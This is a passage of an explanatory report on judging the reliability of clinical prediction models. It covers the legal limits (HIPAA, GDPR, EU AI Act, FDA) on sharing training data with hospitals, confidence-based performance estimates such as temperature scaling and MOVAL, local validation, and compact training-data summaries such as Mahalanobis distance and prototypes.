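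### HIPAA allows more than its reputation suggests

American privacy law depends much more on who holds the data. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most health-care providers, health insurers and the firms, called business associates, that handle patient data for them. It covers protected health information, meaning individually identifiable health data that these organisations hold.

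The minimum-necessary rule requires reasonable efforts to use, request or disclose no more patient information than the purpose needs. A hospital that supplies data for a density check should therefore leave out the outcomes, but it can justify including them for a local-fit check. The rule exempts a care provider's requests for treatment, but a software company building a product is not usually a care provider.

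HIPAA's privacy rule does not cover data that no longer identify anyone, and it offers two ways to reach that point. Under the first, Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most location details and every part of a date except the year. It groups all ages over 89 together. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient. Under the second, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the method and the result. HIPAA sets no numerical limit for "very small".

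A table like the one from Indonesia, with age, sex, six blood measurements and an outcome, would contain nothing on the Safe Harbor list if it came from an American hospital and the oldest patients were grouped. The hospital could normally let a developer ship it to every customer without breaching HIPAA, and a record-based check could run on it unchanged. HIPAA therefore allows some sharing of patient-level data, but it is more restrictive for a model that uses admission dates, doctors' notes or scans. Removing the identifiers from these may remove something the check needs, and the developer would probably have to pay for an expert determination.

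HIPAA also provides for a limited data set, which excludes names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates, towns and postcodes. It is still protected health information, and an organisation may disclose it only for research, public health or health-care operations, which include assessing and improving the quality of care. The recipient must sign a data-use agreement that, among other things, bars it from identifying or contacting the patients. A hospital network might well be able to use this route to compare new patients with older ones from its member hospitals, but a company could not use it to publish the data with its model.

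When a developer trains a model while working for a hospital as a business associate, HIPAA requires their contract to say that the developer will return or destroy all protected health information it still holds when the contract ends, and keep no copies, if this is feasible. If it is not, the developer must go on protecting the data and may use them only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. Wanting the records for future checks would be a weak reason to call destruction infeasible. The return-or-destroy clause covers only protected information, so the developer may keep a de-identified copy if the contract allowed it to de-identify the records. The GDPR similarly requires firms that process data on another organisation's behalf to delete or return the data at the end of the service, whichever the client chooses.

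### Contracts, trade secrets and claims to own the data

Even data de-identified to HIPAA's standard may come with a contract that forbids sharing them. For example, the curators of MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that Nicora and colleagues used for their men-only experiment, removed the identifiers to that standard and shifted all the dates. Researchers who want access must still agree not to share the data and to use them only for scientific research. A company that trained a model on MIMIC-III therefore couldn't send the records to a hospital. The hospital's own researchers could apply for access, but using the records to grade predictions on a ward would go beyond research. The obstacle here is the agreement, which the database's owners could change without any change in the law.

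Hospitals often negotiate for more than confidentiality. In 2017 the University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records, with names removed, to develop models that predict events such as readmission. The agreement barred Google from identifying patients and gave the university a licence to use the resulting models. A patient sued, arguing in part that the dates of service could be used to identify people. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) a federal appeals court rejected the case because the patient had not shown an actual injury, so the court did not decide whether the sharing was lawful. Hospital lawyers can therefore disagree about whether to share records that contain dates, with some citing the lawsuit as a warning and others citing the patient's loss.

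Many contracts make the ownership of medical records seem clearer than it is. Under New Hampshire law, the medical information in a record belongs to the patient, while some other American states give ownership of the record to the doctor or the hospital. In the EU, an organisation that has invested substantially in assembling a database can prevent others from extracting a large part of it, regardless of privacy law. For a developer, physical control of the records and the wording of the agreement usually matter more than ownership. A hospital that holds the only copy can attach any lawful condition to its release.

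Developers may also have commercial reasons to withhold training records. The records can be a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the holder takes reasonable steps to keep them so. Sending them to every customer makes those steps harder to prove, though confidentiality terms help. Sharing a reference summary is also risky, because a competitor might learn from it which kinds of patient the developer had too few of. EU law generally allows someone who has lawfully obtained a product to study and test it, unless a contract says otherwise. But trade-secret law never forbids the owner to disclose, so a company that refuses to support a check on this ground is making a commercial choice, and a hospital with enough bargaining power can ask it to reconsider.

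Training data can be made small enough to share for density checks, but this doesn't change the legal position. SUDO's 302,436 training images would be awkward to send to every hospital, but a nearest-neighbour check needs only their encoded versions. At 1,024 numbers per image and four bytes per number, these take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which is practical to send.

### What safety law requires of the developer and the hospital

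The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs approval from an outside body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act's obligations for these systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The GDPR proposals from the same package are stalled.

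According to a European Parliament summary, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which in health care include emergency triage systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. The amendments freed makers of machinery from overlapping rules. Mondaq, writing about the provisional deal in May 2026, described the result for medical devices as only a partial compromise, so their developers should plan for both the AI rules and medical device law.

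The AI Act's data governance rules are the part of the Act closest to the density principle. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the developer must take account of the particular place and setting where the system will be used. The hospital must also make sure, so far as it controls the input data, that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It can't judge this well if it knows nothing about the training patients, so the Act requires the instructions for use to include relevant information about the training data where appropriate.

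Even a short description of the training data can reveal gross mismatches. In the invented example from the first section, one line giving the training patients' age range would flag the 20-year-old. It would not flag the 70-year-old, whose prediction was doubtful because similar patients had mixed outcomes.

The record-keeping duties in these laws mostly cover logs, test results and descriptions. A developer can keep all of these for a decade without keeping any training patient's data. The table lists which records must exist and for how long, using the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

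| Rule | What the developer or hospital keeps | For how long | Are training patients' records included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Origin, selection and main characteristics of the training data; test results | 10 years after the system goes on the market | No |
| AI Act, logs | Events recorded while the system runs | At least 6 months | No, though logs may contain data on new patients |
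| AI Act, access for assessors and authorities | The training, validation and test datasets, where the assessor needs them | No period stated | Yes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Technical documentation | 10 years after the last device goes on the market, 15 for implants | No |
| US quality-system rule for devices | Design, testing and complaint records | The device's lifetime, and at least 2 years from release | No |

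The assessors' right of access is the strongest legal reason to keep the training data available somewhere. The Act allows remote access, so the developer need not hold a copy if it can arrange that access. If a model was trained in the European Health Data Space, an authority might ask to see the training data years after the access body has deleted them. The developer could then offer only its documentation and perhaps the stored formula. The right of access belongs to assessors and authorities, not to hospitals that deploy the model.

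The AI Act's rule on bias does not help the hospital much either. The 2024 text let developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus has extended this legal basis. But under the original conditions, no other party could access the data, and the developer had to delete them after correcting the bias. A provision with these conditions supports an internal audit but gives developers no basis for sending reference records to customers.

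Post-market monitoring tracks how a model performs on new patients. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime, and the AI Act will add a similar duty for high-risk systems. Developers can largely meet these duties with data from hospitals that use the model, such as how often it raised an alarm, how often it was right, and for which patients. The training records help interpret the results by showing whether the new patients differ from the old ones, but a summary of those records may work equally well.

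### The FDA, and ECRI's work with hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much clinical software. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers of AI devices describe their training and test data when they apply for authorisation, give users information about those data, and consider a plan for monitoring performance after release. The draft does not call for developers to give hospitals the training records.

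HIPAA allows an American hospital to disclose patient information to the manufacturer of an FDA-regulated device, without asking each patient, for activities related to the device's quality, safety or effectiveness. The rule expressly includes surveillance after a product goes on the market. A hospital that refuses on privacy grounds to tell a manufacturer how its model performed is probably reading the law too strictly, although it must still limit what it sends to the minimum necessary.

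The practical methods are less developed than the legal permission. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that runs a reporting network for medical device problems, has received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced this in November 2026 and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, so the evaluation method is at an early stage. ECRI has also extended its reporting network to AI and has begun to receive reports.

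ECRI president Schabacker advised hospital buyers to ask who was represented in the data behind a device, and compared the disclosure suppliers should make to a nutrition label. Such a label is a sensible minimum, and no law prevents suppliers from providing one. Because it describes a group, a hospital can use it to decide whether to buy a model or which patients need a local evaluation first, but a doctor can't use it to find out whether one patient's prediction had much support in the data.

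Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US were all shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use in 2026, and warns that a model's decline at a new hospital can go unnoticed for months. Even so, none of the rules described here requires a density check or a local-fit check on each prediction. The AI Act comes nearest, because it will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, as appropriate, notice anomalies and unexpected performance and decide to disregard an output. Checking each prediction is one good way to make that possible, but a developer could also try to comply by training those people and giving them clear instructions.

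### Where the law forbids a check

The law forbids some versions of a record-based check. The European Health Data Space bars developers from taking patient-level personal data out of a secure processing environment. An American business associate may not keep identifiable records for future use after its contract ends. A European developer may not send identifiable health records to its customers unless an exception covers the transfer. Patient consent could provide that exception, but few developers will have asked thousands of patients to let unnamed hospitals search their records. Member states that want these checks could also write an exception into national law.

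The main obstacle to a developer keeping the records for checking is cost. A European developer needs a stated purpose, a valid ground for using health data, a retention period it can defend, good security and a way to handle erasure requests, all of which take lawyers and money. Keeping the records with the developer is still far easier to justify than 300 copies, and the check could still be run remotely.

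Developers most often go beyond what privacy law requires when the training data is a small table of American patient records. If a model uses only age, sex and a few laboratory values, its developer can usually de-identify the training records and share them, provided its agreements with the data owners allow it. Anyone who tells a hospital that privacy law makes the check impossible should be able to say which rule applies and why neither route to de-identification would work. Often the obstacle will be a contract that nobody has tried to renegotiate.

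In both jurisdictions, a developer has the most freedom while it still has access to the data. It can name reliability checking as a purpose, ask for the right to de-identify the data, and compute a reference summary. If it does none of this before the permit or contract runs out, its customers can check reliability using only the model and their own patients' data.

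## How much can a hospital check with no reference to the training data at all?

A hospital that receives only the finished model can use software to turn the model's output into a confidence score for each patient, then average the scores to estimate how often the model is right. The hospital can also test the model on its own patients, which takes longer but counts real errors.

### Confidence scores from the model's output

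A typical neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible outcome and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The most common confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. In the tumour example from the first section, a patient with a 0.89 probability of a tumour gets a confidence of 0.89. A patient with a 0.03 probability of a tumour gets a confidence of 0.97, the probability of having no tumour.

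Entropy takes all the probabilities into account and measures how evenly the model spreads them. Rescaled so that 1 means certainty and 0 means an even spread, the score is

entropy-based confidence = 1 + Σ p × log_c(p)

where c is the number of possible outcomes and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model chooses between three diagnoses. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of 0.37, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.05, although the highest probability is the same. With only two outcomes, entropy and the highest probability always rank patients in the same order, so entropy adds nothing to a model that predicts death or survival.

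The energy score uses the logits, z, before the model converts them:

energy score = log Σ e^z

The energy score depends on the size of the logits, while the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. Logits of 1 and 3 give an energy score of 3.1, and logits of 5 and 7 give 7.1, but both pairs produce probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The extra information helps if familiar patients tend to produce larger logits. Logistic regression has only one logit, so its energy score rises with the predicted risk.

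### One fitted number in place of the validation data

A confidence of 0.9 is only useful if about 90% of the predictions made with that confidence are right. A model with this property is called calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern neural networks are often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, training can still improve its fit by pushing its confidence closer to 1.

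Their remedy, temperature scaling, takes four steps:

1. The developer sets aside validation patients with known outcomes.
2. It runs the finished model on them and records the logits.
3. It divides all the logits by a number T, the temperature, and finds the T that makes the resulting probabilities fit the outcomes best.
4. It ships T with the model. The hospital's software divides every new patient's logits by T and never needs the validation patients.

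If T is 2, a patient with logits of 0 and 3 has a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.95. The predicted outcome stays the same, so temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. With two outcomes, the ranking of patients by confidence stays the same too. A hospital that flags everyone below 0.9 will flag more patients after scaling, but they will still be the ones who had the lowest confidence before scaling.

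T comes from the developer's data, but unlike the compact summaries in the next section, it doesn't describe the training patients. Guo and colleagues assume that the validation patients and later patients come from the same distribution, but a hospital elsewhere usually wants a check because it doubts that assumption.

### From average confidence to estimated accuracy

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence over a group of patients is an estimate of its accuracy on them, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for the outcomes. The hospital can also use the predicted risks to estimate other measures, such as sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts survival for 100 patients, with an average predicted risk of death of 0.10, and death for 20 patients, with an average predicted risk of 0.70. The hospital can expect about 10 deaths in the first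 group and 14 in the second. The estimated accuracy is (90 + 14) / 120, or 87%, and the estimated sensitivity is 14 / 24, or 58%.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring (Abstract Reprint)*, derived confidence intervals for average-confidence estimates. In their simulations of covariate shift, this simple average beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the best method depended heavily on the case.

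Calibration is the weak point, and it can fail without any visible sign in the output. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a confidence score fitted to one period's outcomes may not stay calibrated after the data shift. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If it still predicts an average risk of 10%, it will predict 100 cases per 1,000 patients when there are 200. They also describe a nine-year study of kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients well while their calibration drifted.

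### MOVAL

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, presented MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's performance on new patients from its output alone. Its main addition is to calibrate each predicted class separately. This matters when one outcome is much more common, because models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. An invented example with 100 validation patients illustrates the problem:

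| | Predicted survival | Predicted death |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Share correct | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Confidence after one shared correction | 0.925 | 0.575 |
| Confidence after class-wise correction | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Overall confidence is 0.915 and accuracy is 0.89, so a shared correction subtracts 0.025 from the confidence of every prediction. This makes the overall estimate correct but moves the confidence of death predictions further from their accuracy. Suppose a hospital with sicker patients uses the model, and half its predictions are of death. If the share of correct predictions in each predicted class is unchanged, the true accuracy is 0.85. The shared correction gives an estimate of 0.75, and the class-wise correction gives 0.85.

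Li and colleagues applied class-wise calibration to several existing methods. One subtracts a fixed difference, as in the example, and another uses temperature scaling with a separate T for each class. A third sets a threshold so that the share of validation patients above it equals the model's accuracy, then counts how many new patients exceed it. They combined these methods with four scores: the highest probability, entropy, energy and Doctor. The MOVAL ensemble averages the calibrated probabilities from three such combinations. Li and colleagues chose different combinations for different tasks and measures, so a developer with a new task would have to choose its own.

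The tool needs no validation data at run time. The developer ships at most one fitted number per class for each method in the ensemble, or at most six numbers for a model with two outcomes. For classification, fitting them takes only about 60 validation examples per class.

The researchers tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three were classification tasks, two using sets of everyday photographs that were deliberately made unbalanced and one using images of skin lesions. The other three were segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines the heart, the prostate or a brain lesion on an MRI scan. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true performance. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, and in segmentation it measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's.

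| Measure estimated | Best existing method | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Classification, AUROC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| Classification, sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Classification, precision | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| Classification, F1 | 20.63 | 14.81 |
| 2D segmentation (heart), F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| 3D segmentation (prostate, brain), F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 |

The error fell by 36.4% for classification accuracy and by just over half for segmentation overlap. Li and colleagues also report a 43% drop in error for real-world classification, which matches the skin-lesion results alone, where the error fell from 6.9 to 3.9 points.

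Those skin-lesion results are the most relevant to a hospital choosing a diagnostic model, because the images came from seven collections at other institutions. Raw average confidence was off by 20.8 points, ordinary temperature scaling by 11.0, and the threshold method with the energy score by 4.9 without class-wise correction. The full ensemble did one point better than that, which is weak evidence in its favor with only seven collections. The other 190 classification shifts were artificial corruptions of photographs, and none of the six tasks used laboratory values or other tabular records.

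The errors for sensitivity and precision are too large for many clinical decisions. If a hospital wants a sepsis model to catch 60% of cases, an estimate that is typically off by 16 points can't establish whether it does. An 8-point error in AUROC could also make a model with a true AUROC of 0.65, the pooled result for Epic's first sepsis model, look like one with 0.73.

Pointwise reliability is easier to estimate for segmentation because one scan contains thousands of pixels, each with its own confidence score. MOVAL can therefore estimate the quality of a single patient's outline and mark the doubtful areas. A model that predicts death gives only one confidence score per patient, so there is nothing to average. Li and colleagues say that MOVAL offers no guarantee for individual predictions.

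### The kind of shift MOVAL assumes

MOVAL is meant for acquisition shift, in which the scanner, the imaging protocol or the site changes but the relation between image and diagnosis stays largely the same. It works best when the new patients come from a similar population, experts label diseases in the same way, and each class is as common as before, though it tolerates some change in how common each class is. A new scanner in the same hospital fits these conditions well. They may not hold when a model moves from an academic hospital to a community hospital, because the patient population may differ, or when treatment changes, because that can alter the relation between inputs and outcomes.

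A better estimator can't remove this limit because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, unlabelled patient data don't contain enough information to determine a model's performance without assumptions linking the old data to the new. Two hospitals could have patients with identical measurements, and therefore identical confidence scores, while twice as many die in one as in the other. Li and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample when estimated performance falls below what the hospital would accept, when the different confidence scores disagree, or when the estimated mix of classes differs greatly from that in the validation set. These triggers are sensible, but none would detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

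### Confidence rises on some unfamiliar patients

The main objection to all these methods is that a model's output is a poor guide to its own reliability once the patients change. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argued this for tabular medical data in *Trust Issues*. Using MIMIC-III and eICU, they trained neural networks and a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, then tested whether various uncertainty scores could identify unfamiliar patients. In this test, an AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence is higher for the unfamiliar patients.

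One test multiplied a single variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Larger errors should be easier to detect, but for most models they were harder, and detection scores ended far below 0.5. Suppose a logistic regression puts the risk of death at 50% for a lactate of 4 and at 65% for 4.4. If someone leaves out the decimal point and enters 44, the predicted risk becomes practically 100%. The model uses only a boundary between death and survival, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary, regardless of how far away the nearest training patient is. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this, because a huge logit is still huge after it is halved. Averaging several networks helps little, since they mostly agree on such extreme inputs.

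Ulmer and colleagues also left whole groups of patients out of training. The scores distinguished newborns from the training patients, but hardly any other group. For emergency admissions they were barely better than guessing, although the models predicted death much less well for these patients, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 against about 0.85 overall. A hospital would notice the decline only after treating several such patients. Swapping the two databases gave weaker evidence against the scores. They often failed to distinguish patients from the other database, but the models still predicted death well for those patients, so high confidence was not necessarily misplaced.

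Later work found the same weakness and one partial exception. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, in the benchmark described earlier, trained three types of network on MIMIC-IV and tried to detect patients from eICU. These are the average AUROCs over five runs:

| Score | Plain network | Residual network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Highest probability after temperature scaling | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
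| Energy | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Distance to the training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

A transformer, which learns how the variables relate to one another, avoided the worst of the overconfidence but still performed far worse than the distance measure. The contrast was smaller for networks trained on eICU, which covers many more hospitals. For those networks, the highest probability scored between 0.51 and 0.74.

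Access to the training data did not solve the harder cases either. When the researchers trained on MIMIC-IV patients over 70 and tested on younger ones, no method scored above 0.57. A hospital without the training data therefore loses a great deal when its patients or measurements are very different from those in the training data, but much less when they differ slightly.

Results on medical images are similar. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on microscope slides, surgical video and brain scans. On unfamiliar images that were still fairly similar to the familiar ones, using the model's highest probability as the detector scored 0.53 on average, with or without temperature scaling, and energy scored 0.49. The best methods that used statistics from the training images reached about 0.8 or more. A model trained to recognise instruments in gallbladder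 operations gave the label "grasper" an average probability of 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments operating on pigs.

A low confidence score is still useful because it can mark a patient close to the boundary between outcomes. In the invented lactate model, confidence would be low for the 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.1, whom the local-fit check also flagged, but high for the 20-year-old with a lactate of 9 after a seizure, whom only the density check caught. A doctor can therefore treat low confidence as a warning, but shouldn't be reassured by high confidence when the patient is unusual.

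### Is the training data the wrong reference anyway?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. This approach, which they call recurring local validation, depends little on the training records. They argue mainly against external validation, in which researchers test a model on one or a few outside datasets and treat success as evidence that it works everywhere. But their argument also counts against using similarity to the training patients as the standard of reliability.

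Youssef and colleagues base their case on the inputs to clinical models. Many models use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order, as well as facts about the patient's body. They remark that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. A density check on age and laboratory values could pass every patient at the second hospital even though the model performed badly there. Local outcomes would reveal this problem, as well as concept drift, which both the density check and the local-fit check can miss.

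The procedure has three stages:

1. The hospital runs the model on past patients whose outcomes it already knows.
2. It runs the model in silent mode on new patients, recording the predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares them with what happens. It can use the same data to fine-tune the model.
3. After deployment, it repeats the comparison at regular intervals.

A hospital can avoid waiting for outcomes, at least for the initial test, by testing the model on past patients. In silent mode, doctors don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't change outcomes until the model goes live.

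### What local validation costs

The number of patients who have the outcome matters more than the total number. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, a hospital needs about 92 patients who had the outcome. If 5% of patients die, that means about 1,840 admissions, or nine months on a ward with 200 admissions a month. Separate figures for men and women would take about twice as long. Deaths in hospital are already in the records, but somebody may have to read the notes to decide whether a patient had sepsis. A hospital can't promptly test a model of ten-year risk on new patients, because it would have to follow them for ten years.

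How often to repeat the test depends on how fast conditions change. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models predicting death stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. A yearly test might catch a decline like that, but it would be far too infrequent for a new epidemic or a change of laboratory equipment.

Researchers are trying to estimate performance with fewer labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests a method that uses 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples together with 1,000 unlabelled ones. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) warns that the error of a label-free estimate may grow steadily over time. Its method tracks the uncertainty of the estimate and, when that becomes too large, requests labels for the cases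 that contribute most to it. A hospital could combine the approaches by using confidence-based estimates from month to month and labelling a small sample of patients' cases whenever the estimates become doubtful. This works where a doctor can label a case with an hour's reading, but not where the label depends on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

### The unusual patient today

Local validation, like monitoring a whole stream of patients, gives only an average. Suppose a hospital finds that the hypothetical lactate model is right for 88% of its last 2,000 patients, only three of whom were under 30. When the 20-year-old arrives after a seizure, that 88% reflects almost entirely older patients. Three younger patients are too few to show how accurate the model is at that age, and the 20-year-old's own outcome will be known too late to guide treatment.

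The hospital could also run the density and local-fit checks from the second section on its own labelled patients. For common kinds of patient, this may be better than using the training records, because the neighbours received the same care and had their blood tested in the same laboratory. For the 20-year-old, the checks would find no close neighbours and flag the prediction. But a patient who is rare at this hospital may have been common in the training data. The prediction might deserve some trust if the developer's 50,000 patients included 400 young people with seizures, but it would deserve very little if they included none. The hospital cannot tell which is true from its own records or the model's confidence.

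## What compact summaries can stand in for the records, and how do they score a patient?

The developer could answer the question about the 20-year-old by stating in one line how many training patients were under 30. A reference summary extends this idea to all the variables together, and the hospital's software uses it to score how unusual each new patient is. In the formulas below, m is the number of variables and n is the number of training patients.

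### Borders for each variable

The simplest summary is the one behind the density test that Nicora and colleagues used in intensive care. For each variable, the developer records where the values of the training patients with each outcome begin and end. That makes four numbers per variable for a model with two outcomes. The score is

density score = 1 − m_x / m

where m_x is the number of variables on which the new patient falls outside the borders. In the invented lactate model, the 20-year-old is outside the border for age but inside the border for lactate, provided some training patients had a lactate above 9. The score is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.1 scores 1.

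The score ignores how far a value falls outside the range, so an age of 49 lowers it as much as an age of 20. One gross error also matters less as the number of variables grows. In a model with 20 variables, a lactate of 4.4 mistyped as 44 lowers the score only to 0.95. Whether the software flags the patient depends on the threshold, which Nicora and colleagues set at the value that best separated right from wrong predictions in a validation set.

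Borders also depend on the most extreme training patients. If the developer's 50,000 patients include a single 20-year-old, the border for age moves to 20, just as it would if they included 400. The developer could ignore the lowest and highest 1% of values for each variable, but with 20 unrelated variables, a third of ordinary patients would then be outside at least one border.

Borders also take no account of correlation, a more serious weakness that Nicora and colleagues acknowledge. Haemoglobin is the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, and haematocrit is the share of blood volume those cells take up, so the two rise and fall together. Suppose the developer standardises both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and finds a correlation of 0.9. Patient A has a value of 2 on both, while patient B has a haemoglobin of 2 and a haematocrit of −2. If the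 borders are at −3 and 3, both patients get a perfect score, even though hardly anyone has patient B's combination and it is more likely to come from a faulty measurement than from an unusual illness.

### The mean and the covariance

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account. The developer stores the mean of each variable and the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. This takes m + m(m+1)/2 numbers. The squared distance of a new patient from the centre of the training data is

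D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the patient's list of values, μ is the list of means and Σ is the covariance matrix. For two standardised variables with values a and b and correlation r, this becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For patient A, D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. For patient B, it is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80. If the training data follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, 99% of patients have a D² below 9.2, so the check passes patient A and flags patient B.

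The sum and difference of the two values show why. Because haemoglobin and haematocrit move together, their sum varies widely among the training patients, with a standard deviation of 1.95, while their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Patient A's sum of 4 is therefore about two standard deviations from average, but patient B's difference of 4 is almost nine. Nicora and colleagues mention that a developer can draw borders in a transformed space, and borders around the sum and the difference would catch patient B too.

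Developers can easily lose this protection without noticing when they drop redundant variables. Correia and colleagues dropped haematocrit from their Indonesian hospital data because it was highly correlated with other variables. That is sensible for prediction, where a redundant variable adds little, but the redundancy is useful for a reliability check because a disagreement between two measurements that normally agree is a sign of trouble. A developer could therefore compute the summary on more variables than the model uses.

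The Mahalanobis distance treats the training patients as a single group around one centre, which hides small subgroups. Suppose 49,600 of the developer's patients have an average age of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and the other 400 are about 20. Using age alone, a new 20-year-old patient has a squared distance (D²) of about 21, compared with 25 if those 400 patients were left out. Both values are well above 6.6, the 99% cut-off for one variable, so the check flags the new patient even though the training data include 400 similar patients.

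A very low D² can also be misleading. If the hospital's software fills in every missing value with the training mean, a patient with no measurements at all gets a D² of 0, the best possible score. No real patient is average on every variable. With 100 variables and bell-shaped data, practically all real patients have a D² between 60 and 150, so the software should treat a value near 0 as a warning.

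For a neural network, the developer can measure the distance on the vector of numbers the network computes internally for each patient, instead of on the raw variables. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the usual form, which uses one mean per class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. A variant called Mahalanobis++ first rescales every vector to the same length, so the score doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers.

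A distance measured inside the network can miss changes that are plain in the raw data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the class-mean version on deliberately altered recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The class-mean distance was better than scores based on the network's predictions at detecting resampled signals, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode. It did worse than chance on recordings whose slow waves had been filtered out, possibly because removing them moved the recordings closer to the centre of the training data.

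### Prototypes and selected patients

If a population contains several groups, a developer can store several typical points, called prototypes. K prototypes take K × m numbers, and a new patient's score is the distance to the nearest prototype. If one prototype lies among the 400 young patients, the 20-year-old passes. Had the developer's data included no young patients, no prototype would be near the 20-year-old, and the software would flag the prediction.

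Whether a small group gets a prototype depends on how the developer chooses them. In subtractive clustering, one of the methods in the benchmark by Correia and colleagues, the software gives each training patient i a potential

P_i = Σ_j exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / (r/2)²)

which is large when many other patients lie within roughly the radius r. The patient with the highest potential becomes the first centre. The software then lowers the potential of everyone nearby, so that the next centre comes from somewhere else, and repeats this until no remaining potential passes a cut-off, by default 15% of the first one. A group of 400 among 50,000 could easily fall below that.

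Every centre that subtractive clustering produces is a real patient's record. Instance selection also keeps real records, after discarding training patients who closely resemble others. K-means clustering uses the average of each cluster as its centre, so a centre matches a real patient only by chance or when the cluster has one member. Learning vector quantisation, which Nicora and colleagues review, trains a set of reference points for each outcome, and these need not be real patients either. A developer who has to keep patient-level data out of the file should use k-means or learning vector quantisation and set a minimum cluster size.

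Nicora and colleagues also describe software that checks whether the instance selection method would keep a new patient if that patient were in the training set. If it would, the patient adds something the training data lacked, and the prediction deserves less trust.

Prototypes need a sensible way to score patients as well as good positions. The two clustering methods in the benchmark by Correia and colleagues did poorly, but they scored each patient by cluster size, which makes someone on the outer edge of a huge cluster look very reliable. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against that score than against prototypes in general.

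### Density models

A density model estimates how common patients like the new one were in the training data. The most direct kind, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every training patient and adds up the bumps:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ_i K(x − x_i)

Here K is the shape of the bump, and each x_i is a training patient's record, so a developer who shares a kernel density estimate also shares the records. Waites and Cummings (2021), in *Differentially Private Normalizing Flows for Privacy-Preserving Density Estimation*, point out that the method has to store the entire dataset to score anyone.

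A Gaussian mixture replaces the n small bumps with a few large ones, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and weight. For m variables and K components, it stores K(m + m(m+1)/2) + K − 1 numbers. A mixture with one component is the same as the mean-and-covariance summary, and one with enough components can approximate any distribution. If the mixture has five components, one might fit the 400 young patients, and the 20-year-old would then score as rare but not unprecedented.

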